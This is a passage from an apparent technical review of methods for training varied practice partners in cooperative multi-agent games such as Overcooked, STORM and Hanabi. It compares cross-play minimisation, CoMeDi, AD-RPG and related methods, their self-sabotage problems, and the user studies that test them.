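An agent that has practised only with its manipulator may play badly with the other agents. A manipulator could exploit this by keeping its agent's training so narrow that the agent fails with everyone else. To prevent this, Lauffer and colleagues add partner-play, a small share of training games in which the agents play with one another for the ordinary reward. They found that a partner-play weight of 0.05 to 0.1 worked better for finding different conventions, while 0.1 to 0.2 worked better for making agents robust. If the weight is too high, the manipulators lose their influence.

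Partner-play may matter more than its small weight suggests. Let ε be this weight, and suppose an agent meets some observation m times in an average game with its manipulator and x times in an average game with another agent. If a helpful action there is worth v with either partner, taking it adds

((1 − ε)m + εx) × v

to the agent's own objective. Unlike the sums for cross-play minimisation and mixed-play, this one has no negative term. An agent that finds itself with an R and an L in the press-and-work game therefore has a reason to work at any positive ε, even if its manipulator never takes it there.

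Different conventions are also possible when ε is small. In the first game, a column player whose manipulator plays row A and whose fellow agent plays row B earns 1 − ε from C and ε from E, so it keeps choosing C as long as ε is below one half.

Lauffer and colleagues set ε to zero in their matrix games, 0.15 in STORM and 0.1 in Overcooked and Hanabi, so training in all the longer games included direct practice in cooperating with the other agents. Rerunning the longer games with ε at zero would show how much the manipulators achieve without that practice.

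### STORM with and without the penalty square

In STORM, two players walk around a grid collecting green and red coins, and each sees only a small area in front of them. When they meet and choose to interact, the game draws one coin at random from each player's collection. Both players earn a point if the colours match.

AD-RPG trained two agents in this game. After about 10,000 episodes, the manipulators had led one agent to collect green coins and the other red. Cross-play scores fell but stayed above zero. When paired, each agent first picked up its usual colour, then responded to the mismatch by collecting a coin of the other colour. If each holds one coin of each colour, they have an even chance of a match. The agents had different conventions but still acted cooperatively, and plain cross-play minimisation would have discouraged that cooperation.

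CoMeDi's policies made no such attempt, and their cross-play score soon fell to zero. In the version with the penalty square in the top-left corner, CoMeDi's policy quickly learned to collect large penalties in cross-play, while AD-RPG's agents avoided the square with every partner. Those penalties rule out the possibility that CoMeDi's zero score only meant both players kept to their own colour.

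In a further version that hides the partner's position, plain cross-play minimisation ended training with a reward of 0.00, while AD-RPG and ordinary self-play both reached 0.98. Training seems to have collapsed, so the zero is weak evidence that sabotage can survive when agents cannot see their partner. A team that earns nothing in self-play or cross-play has an objective of zero, whereas simply copying an honest convention would have scored about 1 − α.

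Lauffer and colleagues also used this version to attack trained agents. The unconstrained adversary, which collects no coins, could not separate good agents from bad ones. They then trained a rational adversary, with a manipulator, to do well with a second agent and badly with the one under attack. This lowered the self-play agent's score from 0.98 to 0.16 and the AD-RPG agent's from 0.98 to 0.25, but an agent trained against similar rational adversaries still scored 0.84. The rationality constraint prevented sabotage in both this attack and a simpler one that only tried to lower the victim's score, but the simpler attack missed the weakness and left the first two agents at 0.96.

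### Cramped Room

In Cramped Room, the three methods gave these scores, where each dish is worth 20 points:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-play minimisation | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| AD-RPG | 240 | 240 |

With the first two methods, cross-play teams served about one dish every 16 games and one every 10 games, respectively. CoMeDi's agents blocked the plate dispenser in cross-play, as the plain method's agents did.

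These agents evidently distinguish between partners, since a CoMeDi team that serves 11 dishes in self-play can't be blocking the dispenser throughout. Mixed-play therefore failed to stop agents from using what they noticed about their partner, a different failure from the one in the one-move game. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that STORM and Overcooked may also have the one-move game's structure, but their experiments don't isolate it. They give detailed settings for rational policy gradient but not the α and β they used for CoMeDi, and too small a β could have caused the same blocking.

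From AD-RPG's perfect cross-play score, they infer that Cramped Room has very little genuine variety and that agents score badly together there only if training rewards sabotage. Ordinary self-play gives some support, since the agents that Gessler and colleagues trained this way lost almost nothing in cross-play. However, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports a larger loss in the same kitchen, from 253 points in self-play to 187 in cross-play over ten seeds. The lower score still represents more than nine dishes, but the drop suggests that some honest teams do get in each other's way.

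Lauffer and colleagues' counterclockwise adversary, which held a self-play agent to 4.6 points, is a clearer exception. If a counterclockwise team can serve about as many dishes as a clockwise one, two such teams would each have an objective close to 240 at α = 0.25. AD-RPG's two agents reached only 240 − 0.25 × 240, or 180. Either the manipulators failed to find the difference in direction, or the agents learned through partner-play to give way to a cook coming from either side. In the second case, the agents may well have different habits that no longer affect the score.

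### The disagreement with XPM-WM

XPM-WM, the world-model method of Loo and colleagues, also used an α of 0.25 in this kitchen, but its partners served 10.23 dishes in self-play and 0.43 in cross-play. If Lauffer and colleagues are right about the kitchen, the low cross-play score is a sign of sabotage rather than variety.

Differences in walking direction can't explain a score this low. The eight partners form 28 pairs. If the partners differed only in direction, at least 12 pairs would walk the same way. If those pairs did as well as in self-play and the others scored nothing, the average would be about 4.4 dishes. The actual average of 0.43 allows only one fully compatible pair, so the population would need at least seven mutually incompatible ways of working, and it is hard to think of that many for a kitchen this small.

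However, XPM-WM's partners can work with some unfamiliar teammates. Loo and colleagues trained ego agents with partners from LIPO or CoMeDi, then paired them with a fresh XPM-WM population in Cramped Room. These teams averaged 6.35 and 6.49 dishes, although the ego agents had never trained with an XPM-WM partner. They could not have done so if the partners always blocked the dispenser when paired with strangers. But these ego agents have memory and long practice with difficult partners, so they may have learned to satisfy a handshake or get round an obstruction. The partners could also just be brittle, succeeding only with a teammate that adapts to them.

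Replacing one player midway through a failed game would distinguish between these explanations. A researcher would stop an XPM-WM cross-play game at various points and replace one player with a strong one trained to do well with the remaining partner from there on. If the new team soon served soup, the remaining partner would have cooperated with a capable teammate. If no replacement could get soup served, the remaining partner was preventing it. The replacement has to happen mid-game because a saboteur that uses a handshake looks competent when paired with such a player from the start.

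The replacement would also have to be good enough, which is hard to ensure when it learns from scratch. *JaxAHT* handles this by testing each partner with every best response trained for the set and keeping the highest score. It would also help to compare how long each player stands at the dispenser in self-play and in cross-play.

Another useful experiment would be to train eight agents with AD-RPG in the same version of the kitchen, using several values of ε. If cross-play scores stayed near 240 even with very little partner-play, XPM-WM's low score would look much more like sabotage. If cross-play scores fell while a replacement player could still cooperate with every agent, Cramped Room would allow more variety without sabotage than Lauffer and colleagues think.

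### Training costs and reliability

Step 4 of the algorithm needs higher-order gradients, which measure how changing the manipulator would alter the way the agent changes. In Lauffer and colleagues' experiments, plain cross-play minimisation took about twice as long as ordinary training because it had twice as many agents, and AD-RPG took about three times as long as that. They expect the extra time to grow roughly in proportion to the number of agents, but they tested only populations of two.

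Estimates of higher-order gradients from sampled games also have high variance, so training needs large batches. The manipulators often need a much higher learning rate than the agents, 80 times as high in STORM. Lauffer and colleagues used a simpler learning method than PPO because PPO's limit on each update might interfere with the gradients.

The number of lookahead steps can matter too. In the small game between a learner and an adversary, training settled on the even mixture only when there were enough steps. In rock-paper-scissors, used as a competitive test case, it took more than eight. An earlier draft by Lauffer and colleagues reports that poor settings sometimes made a manipulator's policy collapse and earn almost nothing. It also reports that the attack in Cramped Room found a weakness in only two of five runs, with scores of 4.6 and 15.1.

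There is also no proof that the agents end up rational. Each agent takes small steps towards a best response to a manipulator that keeps changing, and may end up far from one. Lauffer and colleagues do not settle under what conditions the algorithm would satisfy its own constraint.

### Worse conventions that people might use

The constraint allows conventions that are worse than the best one, as long as neither player could do better by changing their action alone. For example, if A with C scores 0.7 and B with E scores 1, C is still the best reply to a partner who picks A. The constraint removes habits that would be a mistake with any partner, including some that people have.

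Lauffer and colleagues give an example in which only column E survives:

| | Column C | Column D | Column E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Row B | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

Plain cross-play minimisation produces one team that plays A with C and another that plays B with D. At α = 0.25, each team scores 0.9 on the objective, compared with 0.75 if both used E. Lauffer and colleagues call this variety artificial. Under AD-RPG, both teams choose E.

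Charakorn and colleagues designed LIPO partly to find solutions that are "important, albeit sub-optimal", and C and D could be such solutions. Perhaps E is hard to notice, and many people settle for the 0.9 they can get with C or D. An ego agent that chooses the row and has practised only with E scores 1 whichever row it picks, so it never learns that A suits a partner who picks C and B suits one who picks D. Over several rounds, an agent that had practised with both kinds of partner could watch the stranger's first choice and then pick the row that suits it.

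Suppose AD-RPG's two teams both use row A, which can happen because nothing in the game makes them choose different rows. Strangers who split equally between C and D, the two 0.9 conventions, would average 0.725 with their best match in AD-RPG's set and 0.9 with their best match in the supposedly artificial set. Strangers who use E would average 1 with AD-RPG's set and 0.95 with the artificial one. The artificial set therefore has better coverage if more than about 22% of strangers use C or D.

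The dominated column in the first game is much less useful for practice. Strangers who pick C or D there both need a partner who picks row A, so an ego agent that has practised with C already knows how to respond to D. In the last game, C and D need different replies, and practising with E teaches the ego agent neither. A partner's value for practice depends on whether it requires a new response from the ego agent, but the rationality constraint tests only whether the partner could have earned more.

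## Can varied partners be made without rewarding a low joint score?

The methods described so far all reward a policy for a low joint score, then try to stop it from earning that reward through sabotage. Other methods restrict which policies can act on the reward, or drop it.

### Choosing among ready-made partners

In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe GOAT, a method that keeps the reward but gives it to an adversary that can only choose partners, not train them. A generative model of cooperative play produces the partners.

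The model is a variational autoencoder, made of two neural networks. An encoder compresses a recorded game into a code of 16 numbers, and a decoder predicts the player's next action from a code and the game so far. Once the model is trained on enough games, each code gives a partner policy, and codes between those of two recorded partners tend to give a blend of the two.

Chaudhary and colleagues recorded 100,000 games between simulated partners, trained the model on them and then froze it. The adversary is a small network that picks codes. For a partner P and an ego agent E, its reward is

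J(P, P) − J(P, E),

which is cross-play minimisation with α at 1. The ego agent trains with the partners that the adversary picks. As it learns to handle one kind, the adversary gains more from moving to another.

The adversary still has the same incentive to sabotage, but it can't act on it unless some code already produces sabotage. In the press-and-work game, a decoder trained on games where everyone works would make Work very likely after any pair of buttons. The adversary could choose which button the partner presses, but it couldn't train the partner to idle. The same restriction helps in the one-move game with the dominated column D, where hiding the partner's identity doesn't, because few codes will produce D if no recorded team picks it.

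Chaudhary and colleagues go further and write that the model is "not capable of simulating self-sabotage or handshaking behaviors". One of their experiments suggests a weaker conclusion. They trained an adversary only to lower the ego agent's score, without the self-play term, and it mostly stayed in one region of codes. One partner from this adversary stood still in a corner. The frozen model could therefore produce a useless partner, and the self-play term was needed to steer the adversary away from it, since two copies that stand still score nothing. But the self-play term can't exclude a partner that stands still only with outsiders, so keeping such partners out depends on the recorded games.

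For Overcooked, the decoder's training games came from a Maximum Entropy Population (MEP), whose members earn a bonus for varied actions and no reward for low cross-play. For a one-step matrix game, Chaudhary and colleagues used CoMeDi's partners because they considered their play cooperative. That is reasonable, since a one-step game leaves no time for a handshake. In Cramped Room, however, CoMeDi's agents blocked the plate dispenser when Lauffer and colleagues paired them with outsiders. A decoder trained on those games could learn to block the dispenser too, and the adversary would be rewarded for finding the code that makes it do so.

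GOAT is also limited by the gaps in its source population. It can blend recorded habits and concentrate on the ones the ego agent handles badly, but it is unlikely to produce a convention very different from any in the recordings. MEP's bonus rewards statistical variety, so the recordings may contain many differences that don't matter to a partner. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends heavily on how well the model is trained and how much data it has.

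In the test of GOAT, 40 people each played six rounds of Overcooked, one with each of six agents. The most informative comparison is with GAMMA, an earlier method that draws codes at random from the same kind of model. In Counter Circuit, the two did not differ significantly. In Multi-Strategy Counter, a kitchen where players can cook with onions or tomatoes, GOAT scored 38% higher, which suggests that choosing difficult partners helps when there are more strategies to learn. The published significance tests probably overstate how certain these results are. One gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is hard to get from 40 people unless the test treats many observations from each person as independent.

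### Blocking states

*State-Blocked Coordination* removes the reward for failure. Each partner tries to do the task well with its own copies while avoiding certain states, so it may have to find another route to success. As *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* defines it, a partner's reward at each step is

r − b if the next state is blocked, and r otherwise,

where r is the ordinary task reward and b is the size of the penalty. In practice, the researchers use a smoother version that also penalises states close to a blocked one:

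r − b × the sum, over blocked states, of 1/(distance to the blocked state + a small constant).

A single network plays all the partners, taking the blocked states as an extra input. The ego agent is a separate network that doesn't receive this input. It trains on the ordinary reward, half the time with copies of itself and half the time with these partners.

Blocking the wrong state can make a partner useless. If a cook can't go near the plates, it can't serve soup. The method therefore estimates how much each state matters:

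gap(s) = expected return with nothing blocked − expected return with s blocked.

It then picks s with a probability proportional to exp(−h × gap(s)). The strength h rises from 0 to 1 during training, so every state is equally likely to be picked at first and the essential ones are rarely picked later. When h is 1, a state whose gap is 3 points larger than another's is picked about a twentieth as often. In Counter Circuit, ego agents from different training runs averaged 168 points when paired with each other under this rule, and 119 when the blocked states were chosen uniformly.

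No partner trains in a game that penalises it for a high team score. In the earlier sum for a helpful action, (s − αx) × v, α is zero, so a partner gains nothing by refusing to help unless helping means going near a blocked state. Partners may still be brittle in states they haven't practised in. They also take detours that lose some reward, which would count as mild self-sabotage under Lauffer and colleagues' definition, because an added objective causes the loss. But they take these detours to avoid certain places, regardless of who they are playing with.

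The clearest result comes from *Multi-Destination Spread*. Four agents start at the centre of a five-by-five grid and try to cover four goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Each of the 100 steps earns 10 points if all four goals are covered, and 5, 2 or 1 if three, two or one are. Agents trained by independent self-play scored 990 with their own copies and 77 with agents from other runs. With State-Blocked Coordination, the scores were 982 and 957. The best of the four other methods in the comparison reached 236 in cross-play. These scores are for finished ego agents rather than practice partners, so high cross-play is the goal.

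Disagreement over goals can't fully explain the score of 77. An agent that joins three partners from another run should head for the free goal about a quarter of the time, which earns 10 points a step. Otherwise it collides with one partner while the other two cover their goals, which earns 2 points a step. That averages 4 points a step, or about 400 a game. The self-play agents must therefore have been brittle as well, and practice in unfamiliar positions may account for part of the improvement. Random moves alone don't seem to provide this practice, since E3T, which trains with partners that sometimes act at random, scored only 131.

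### Differences that depend on places

Blocking a state makes a partner go somewhere else, but it doesn't ensure that the partner needs a different response. In Overcooked, blocking a floor tile may only produce another walking route that existing partners can already work with. The rule for choosing states can make this more likely because it favours states with a small gap. States that good teams never visit have a gap close to zero, so the rule favours them even though blocking them changes almost nothing. It less often picks a state whose loss would force the team into a different but less rewarding convention, because the gap is larger.

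In Blind Bandits, a partner can avoid a blocked state without changing convention. Suppose each state records the moves so far, and training blocks exactly one state. A team that earns S can always avoid that state by changing one of the four steps that don't matter, so it has no reason to look for the G convention. Blocking both states in which the first player has started with left would rule out S, but the researchers found that blocking at most one state worked best in five of their six tasks. The smoother penalty might push the team further, depending on how the method measures distance between states.

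The researchers report that blocking mainly changed the paths the cooks walked in Overcooked, but training with the blocked partners evidently still helped. Ego agents from different runs scored an average of 316 together in Coordination Ring, compared with 41 for self-play, and 168 in Counter Circuit, compared with 32. When the researchers removed the blocked partners from training in Counter Circuit, the score fell to 38. However, they did not compare the method with any that minimises cross-play, so the results can't show whether it misses conventions that LIPO or CoMeDi would find.

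Other methods vary the players' abilities instead. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) gives each partner its own reaction delays and limits on noticing small changes in speed and angle. In its game, one player controls a spacecraft's main engine and the other controls its side thrusters. Each partner first learns to land the craft alone, for the ordinary reward, so it has no teammate to recognise or sabotage. Ego agents trained with these partners matched the strongest baselines in preliminary tests with unfamiliar partners. However, differences in timing and perception are unlikely to produce different ways of dividing up a task like cooking.

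*Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (2025) creates partners during training and selects the ones the ego agent can currently learn the most from. A partner that nobody can work with should rarely be selected, because the ego agent has nothing to learn from it.

### Partners that a low-score reward misses

Rewarding low cross-play can also leave out useful partners even when no partner sabotages. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* instead starts from the responses that an ego agent needs. A coverage set contains at least one best response to every possible partner. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. The ideal set of practice partners would include at least one partner for each policy in the minimum coverage set.

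The paper illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of three actions, without information about the other's choices that would let them use a handshake:

| | Partner chooses 1 | Partner chooses 2 | Partner chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego agent chooses 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Ego agent chooses 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Ego agent chooses 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The best response to each action is to match it, so the ego agent needs to practise with all three kinds of partner. If it has learned only the first two responses, it earns 4 instead of 6 with a partner who chooses action 3.

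A set with one partner for each action has a self-play total of 22 and a cross-play total of 16. Replacing the third partner with a second copy of the one that chooses 2 leaves the self-play total at 22 but lowers the cross-play total to 12. The copy gets 6 with the original and nothing with the partner that chooses 1, whereas the third partner gets 4 with each. If the objective is total self-play minus α times total cross-play, the set with the duplicate scores higher at every positive α.

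This calculation adds up the cross-play scores, but LIPO as Charakorn and colleagues defined it penalises only the highest one. That changes the result. Suppose the first two partners already choose 1 and 2. A third partner would have one of these objectives:

- choosing 1 again: 10 − 10α
- choosing 2 again: 6 − 6α
- choosing 3: 6 − 4α.

The missing partner wins if α is above two-thirds. At an α of 0.5, the value Sarkar and colleagues used in Overcooked, duplicating the first partner scores 5 and adding the missing one scores 4. The earlier four-corner example also depends on summing the scores. With LIPO's original penalty, the complete set scores 36 − 24α and the rival 40 − 40α, so the complete set wins once α is above a quarter. The argument therefore holds at every α for a summed penalty, but for the original penalty these two games show only that a low α can miss partners.

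### A margin instead of a penalty

The paper's alternative, L-BRDiv, trains each partner together with a policy meant to be its best response. It maximises the total score of these matched pairs, subject to two conditions:

1. Each partner must score at least a margin τ more with its own response policy than with any other.
2. Each response policy must score at least τ more with its own partner than with any other.

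With τ = 1 in the three-action game, the complete set satisfies both conditions because every matched pair scores at least 6 and every mismatched pair at most 4. The set with the duplicate fails because a partner that chooses 2 scores the same with both copies of its response.

L-BRDiv enforces the conditions with learned weights called Lagrange multipliers. A weight grows while the policies violate its condition and shrinks towards zero once they satisfy it. Researchers therefore don't have to tune α, but they must still choose τ and the number of partners. L-BRDiv found all three responses in this game, while LIPO and the related method BRDiv found two. In a version of Level-Based Foraging with six possible orders for collecting the food, L-BRDiv found four of the orders in one run and five in each of the other three runs.

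A margin limits the reward for failure but doesn't remove it. Suppose a researcher asks for two partners in the press-and-work game. Two honest partners would be fully compatible and so fail the conditions, but partners that use a handshake can satisfy them. These partners only have to refuse often enough to lose τ, and they gain nothing by lowering the cross-play score further. With a fixed α, each further point lost would still raise the objective.

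The experiments couldn't test this because the researchers hid information about teammates to prevent sabotage. They also argue that a general method shouldn't exclude sabotaging partners, since real teammates may behave that way, but they suggest future work on discouraging them.

L-BRDiv's success in small games has not clearly carried over to larger ones. *JaxAHT* compared methods across five tasks with equal training budgets, and ROTATE, CoMeDi and Fictitious Co-Play were the strongest overall. Fictitious Co-Play runs ordinary self-play several times and keeps versions of the agents from different stages of training as partners. It never rewards a low joint score, yet it came first in at least one task.

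## Do sabotage-free partners train better teammates?

Researchers generate partners to train an ego agent, so removing sabotage is worthwhile only if the ego agent then does better with partners it has not trained with. Whether it does depends partly on how it learns from its training partners.

An ego agent that trains by playing with self-sabotaging partners may waste games on partners that never cooperate, or on learning the handshakes that others require. Some training methods add to this waste by choosing difficult partners more often. For example, if a method chose partners in proportion to their difficulty rank, a partner that never cooperates and ranks hardest of eight would take up about 22% of the games, instead of the 12.5% it would get if all partners were chosen equally often.

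An ego agent can also learn by imitating recordings of its partners in self-play. In these games, two copies of the same partner perform their handshake, such as a pointless move with a plate, and the ego agent may learn to copy it. But it almost never sees what a partner does when the handshake fails.

### The CoMeDi user study

Sarkar and colleagues generated three sets of eight partners, one with mixed-play (β = 1), one without it (β = 0) and one with ADAP, the statistical diversity method. For each set, they trained one ego agent to score well with a copy of itself and to imitate the partners' actions in recorded self-play games. They trained a fourth agent by self-play alone.

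The 25 participants, recruited online, played two 40-second rounds with each agent in random order, first in Cramped Room and then in Coordination Ring. The table shows the average number of dishes served, and each ego agent's score when paired with a copy of itself.

| Ego agent's partners | Coordination Ring, with people | Coordination Ring, own copy | Cramped Room, with people | Cramped Room, own copy |
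|---|---|---|---|---|
| With mixed-play (CoMeDi) | 3.68 | 5.36 | 4.72 | 5.52 |
| Without mixed-play | 2.48 | 3.06 | 4.28 | 4.68 |
| ADAP | 2.24 | 1.90 | 3.36 | 2.75 |
| None (self-play) | 2.08 | 3.47 | 3.68 | 4.36 |

The CoMeDi agent did significantly better than the other three in both kitchens. In Coordination Ring, it also beat the expert human's average of 3.25, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.045). In Cramped Room, even the agent trained without mixed-play beat the expert.

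The ego agents never played with their partners, so sabotage by those partners can't have affected them directly. The first two rows are therefore not a direct test of removing sabotage, even though the two sets of partners differed only in β. Some participants' comments about the agent trained without mixed-play sound like descriptions of sabotage. One person said that after a perfect first round it became "too lazy to pick up an onion or the plate". However, people made similar complaints about the self-play agent, which had no partners to copy. Even the CoMeDi agent sometimes stood holding an onion in Cramped Room, waiting for the person to fetch a plate. Sarkar and colleagues explain that this situation never came up in the recorded games, so the agent had not learned to put the onion down and fetch the plate itself.

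Imitation also kept the ego agent from learning much of what mixed-play is supposed to teach. The partners had practised recovering from odd states, but the recordings the ego agent imitated contained only ordinary self-play, so mixed-play could help the agent only by changing how the partners played with copies of themselves.

Mixed-play also changed the partners' skill. In Coordination Ring, even the weakest partner trained with mixed-play did better in self-play than the strongest one trained without it. An agent that learns by imitating better cooks should become a better cook itself. When each agent played with a copy of itself, the CoMeDi agent served 2.30 more dishes than the agent trained without mixed-play in Coordination Ring and 0.84 more in Cramped Room. When the agents played with people, the lead was about half as large, at 1.20 and 0.44 dishes. If each cook contributes half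 of a team's output, a difference in skill alone would produce this result.

Skill doesn't explain all the results in the table. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agent did better than the agent trained without mixed-play when each was paired with a copy of itself, but worse when paired with people. Training with varied partners therefore seems to help even when some of them may sabotage.

To see which conventions came up when people played with the CoMeDi agent, Sarkar and colleagues also trained a classifier to match the agent's observations to one of its eight partners' conventions. In Coordination Ring, the classifier matched 2,349 of 5,000 observations to a single convention with a probability above one half. Of these, 50% matched the first convention, which came from plain self-play, 25% the third and 15% the eighth. Twenty of the 25 people followed the first convention more than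 any other.

Both sets of partners start with a self-play convention, so including one can't explain the benefit of mixed-play. The self-play agent came last with people, so knowing the most common convention was not enough to play well with them. Nobody followed a single convention throughout, and Sarkar and colleagues attribute part of the CoMeDi agent's success to its handling of deviations. In Cramped Room, only 5% of the matched observations fitted the first convention, while 45% fitted the fifth and 25% the second. The later conventions seem to have mattered more there, although the benefit of mixed-play was smaller. However, the classifier can't identify who chose the convention, because the agent's observations depend on both cooks.

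Sarkar and colleagues also tested the agents in all five standard kitchens with two partners from earlier research, neither of which was made by minimising cross-play. One had been trained with a model of human play. The CoMeDi agent did better than the agent trained without mixed-play in eight of the ten combinations of kitchen and partner. Across all ten, the CoMeDi agent served an average of 2.96 dishes, the self-play agent 2.29 and the agent trained without mixed-play 2.11.

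When paired with copies of themselves, the three agents averaged 5.56, 5.47 and 3.24 dishes respectively. The CoMeDi and self-play agents were about equally skilled, so the CoMeDi agent's lead over the self-play agent is good evidence that varied partners help. The CoMeDi agent's lead over the agent trained without mixed-play could again come largely from greater skill.

### Repairing existing partners

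A more direct approach is to start with partners from cross-play minimisation and change how they treat outsiders. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2024), in *Diversity Is Not All You Need*, did this in a version of Overcooked with several recipes. They measured three properties of a set of partners:

- diversity, or how widely the set as a whole spreads over the recipes
- specialisation, or how consistently each partner sticks to its own recipe
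- overfitting, or how often partners fail with an "oracle generalist", a reference agent that stands in for an ideal teammate.

Cross-play minimisation produced diverse, specialised partners, but they were overfit. Mixed-play reduced the overfitting, but the partners could lose their specialities. This can also happen when β is set too high.

The alternative, SpecTRL, trains a new partner to earn the ordinary reward in games with an original partner. The new partner earns more by getting the original to cooperate, so it learns the original's speciality without learning to refuse help. A second version, which also trains the new partner to imitate the original's actions, removed the overfitting while keeping the set of partners diverse.

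Ego agents trained with the repaired sets were more robust than those trained with the originals. This is the best evidence so far that partners' behaviour towards outsiders affects the ego agent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sabotage, because a brittle partner also fails with an ideal teammate, and the extra training may have changed the partners in other ways.

### Ego agents trained with LIPO, CoMeDi and XPM-WM

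Loo and colleagues trained their ego agents by having them play with the partners, so sabotage could affect them directly. All the ego agents learned with HiPT, which gives them memory. Loo and colleagues then generated new partners with each of the three methods for testing. The table gives the average number of dishes across the five standard kitchens.

| Test partners | Ego agent trained with LIPO | Ego agent trained with CoMeDi | Ego agent trained with XPM-WM |
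|---|---|---|---|
| LIPO | 5.66 | 5.34 | 4.88 |
| CoMeDi | 6.42 | 6.25 | 6.18 |
| XPM-WM | 4.88 | 3.75 | 6.62 |
| Average | 5.66 | 5.11 | 5.80 |

LIPO is the only one of the three without a safeguard, yet its ego agent came a close second. If sabotage among practice partners did serious harm, we would expect LIPO's agent to come last. However, the very low cross-play scores of XPM-WM's partners suggest that they may sabotage too, so this may not be a comparison of sabotaging partners with sabotage-free ones.

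The ranking depends on which test partners are included. The XPM-WM agent comes first only because of its score with new XPM-WM partners. Without them, the LIPO agent moves from last to first with an average of 6.04, followed by the CoMeDi agent at 5.80 and the XPM-WM agent at 5.53. If the XPM-WM test partners sabotage, the XPM-WM agent may lead because it learned to pass handshakes or work around obstruction, a skill few strangers would require. If they have unusual but honest conventions, its lead is a sign of real adaptability.

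The results also vary by kitchen. The LIPO agent did best in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, the CoMeDi agent in Forced Coordination, and the XPM-WM agent in Counter Circuit. In Cramped Room, the averages were nearly equal, at 7.01, 7.03 and 7.04. A method with a general advantage should win more consistently. The published standard errors for the overall averages are only 0.04 dishes, but they measure variation between games, and a new set of practice partners could change the scores by much more.

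Loo and colleagues repeated the comparison in one kitchen from Overcooked v2, where the cooks see only the squares next to them and a sign in the middle shows which recipe to make. The ego agents' average reward was 13.55 when trained with LIPO, 13.27 with CoMeDi and 15.05 with XPM-WM. The XPM-WM agent did best with all three groups of test partners, so its lead doesn't depend on testing it with partners made by XPM-WM. But CoMeDi also has a safeguard against sabotage, and its agent did slightly worse than LIPO's, so having a safeguard can't by itself explain the XPM-WM agent's success.

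### The XPM-WM human study

Loo and colleagues also recruited 40 people from their university to play with the same three ego agents for the standard kitchens. Each participant played 20 games in person, with kitchens and agents in random order. If the 800 games were spread evenly, each agent played about 53 in each kitchen. Loo and colleagues describe the three agents' scores as similar.

They also checked whether each agent could adapt to different habits. They identified people who filled soup bowls, picked up onions or moved around much more or much less than average, then compared their scores with the overall average for each agent. With the XPM-WM agent, people who often filled bowls served 0.74 more dishes than average and those who seldom did served 0.43 fewer. The differences were larger with the LIPO agent (1.76 more and 1.17 fewer) and the CoMeDi agent (1.72 more and 1.87 fewer).

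Loo and colleagues conclude that the XPM-WM agent's scores varied least across all these groups. Their figures support this for filling bowls and moving around, but not for picking up onions, where its scores ranged from 1.30 above average to 1.33 below and the other two agents' scores varied less. The measure also mixes habits with skill. Every dish needs onions and a bowl, so a person who handles more of them may just be a faster cook.

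This study found no evidence that a safeguard makes an ego agent better with people, whereas the scores of the agents in Sarkar and colleagues' study differed by more than a dish in Coordination Ring. The training methods may explain the difference. An agent that imitates weak partners picks up their weaknesses, but one that plays with them for 100 million steps can still become skilled. The ego agent in this study also has memory, which lets it adjust to a partner during the game, while Sarkar and colleagues' agents could not.

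### The cross-play grids

Lauffer and colleagues trained 30 agents and tested them by pairing them all with one another. Ten came from ordinary self-play, half of them with a high entropy bonus. The other 20 came from five runs of plain cross-play minimisation and five of AD-RPG, the team's version with the rationality constraint. Each run produced two agents. The team ran 1,000 games for each pairing, with separate results for the two seats.

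In Forced Coordination, a counter divides the kitchen and one cook has to pass onions to the other. Even the two groups of self-play agents were completely incompatible there. The AD-RPG agents did almost perfectly with every partner when they received the onions. Some of those partners were trained by plain cross-play minimisation, so they must have kept passing onions to partners they had not trained with. Either these agents did not sabotage when passing onions, or the AD-RPG agents had learned to avoid triggering the sabotage. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, AD-RPG agents from different runs also did much better together than self-play agents did.

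This is strong evidence that AD-RPG produces adaptable agents, but it doesn't show that they make good practice partners, because Lauffer and colleagues tested the generated agents themselves and did not train a separate ego agent with them. An agent trained to make outsiders fail will be a poor teammate, but an ego agent might still learn something useful from training with it. Partner-play alone could also have made the AD-RPG agents more adaptable. The grids did not include CoMeDi, so they don't show whether AD-RPG's agents are better teammates than agents trained with mixed-play.

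In smaller versions of Hanabi with three or four colours, self-play agents with a high entropy bonus did much better together than those with a low one. Lauffer and colleagues suspect that the high-bonus agents had settled on very similar strategies. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) raises the same problem for Overcooked, where agents from different runs might all learn to walk clockwise and so score well together, but be unable to play with someone who walks the other way.

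### Scripted partners and people

Test partners written by hand avoid some of these problems, because researchers can see exactly what the partners do and can leave out sabotage. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) used such partners to test CoMeDi and other methods in four games. It also tested its own method, in which a language model describes varied ways of playing and writes a program for each. None of these programs learns from a reward for low scores.

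Each ego agent's score is the one it got with the scripted partner it did worst with. In the rendezvous task, the CoMeDi agent averaged 1.40, almost the same as the PopGen agent's 1.41, while the self-play agent scored zero. In Overcooked, CoMeDi came second with 11.2, behind PopGen's 31.2, although PopGen's score varied greatly between runs. But CoMeDi came last in Level-Based Foraging and in a hunting game, behind even self-play.

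Partners with a safeguard therefore don't guarantee a better ego agent. However, the CoMeDi agent's partners may not be to blame, because it again learned partly by imitating self-play recordings, while the others learned only by playing. In Overcooked, 68% of the subtasks the CoMeDi agent completed were putting onions in the pot and only 6% were taking soup out, so it had not learned to take over whichever job its partner left undone. Teiletche and colleagues did not test cross-play minimisation without a safeguard, so their results can't show how much mixed-play helped.

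Scripted partners may still not be much like people. Simmons and colleagues point out that researchers rarely check whether rankings from games between artificial agents also hold with people. They have planned a study with 100 participants to test this for their own spacecraft game.

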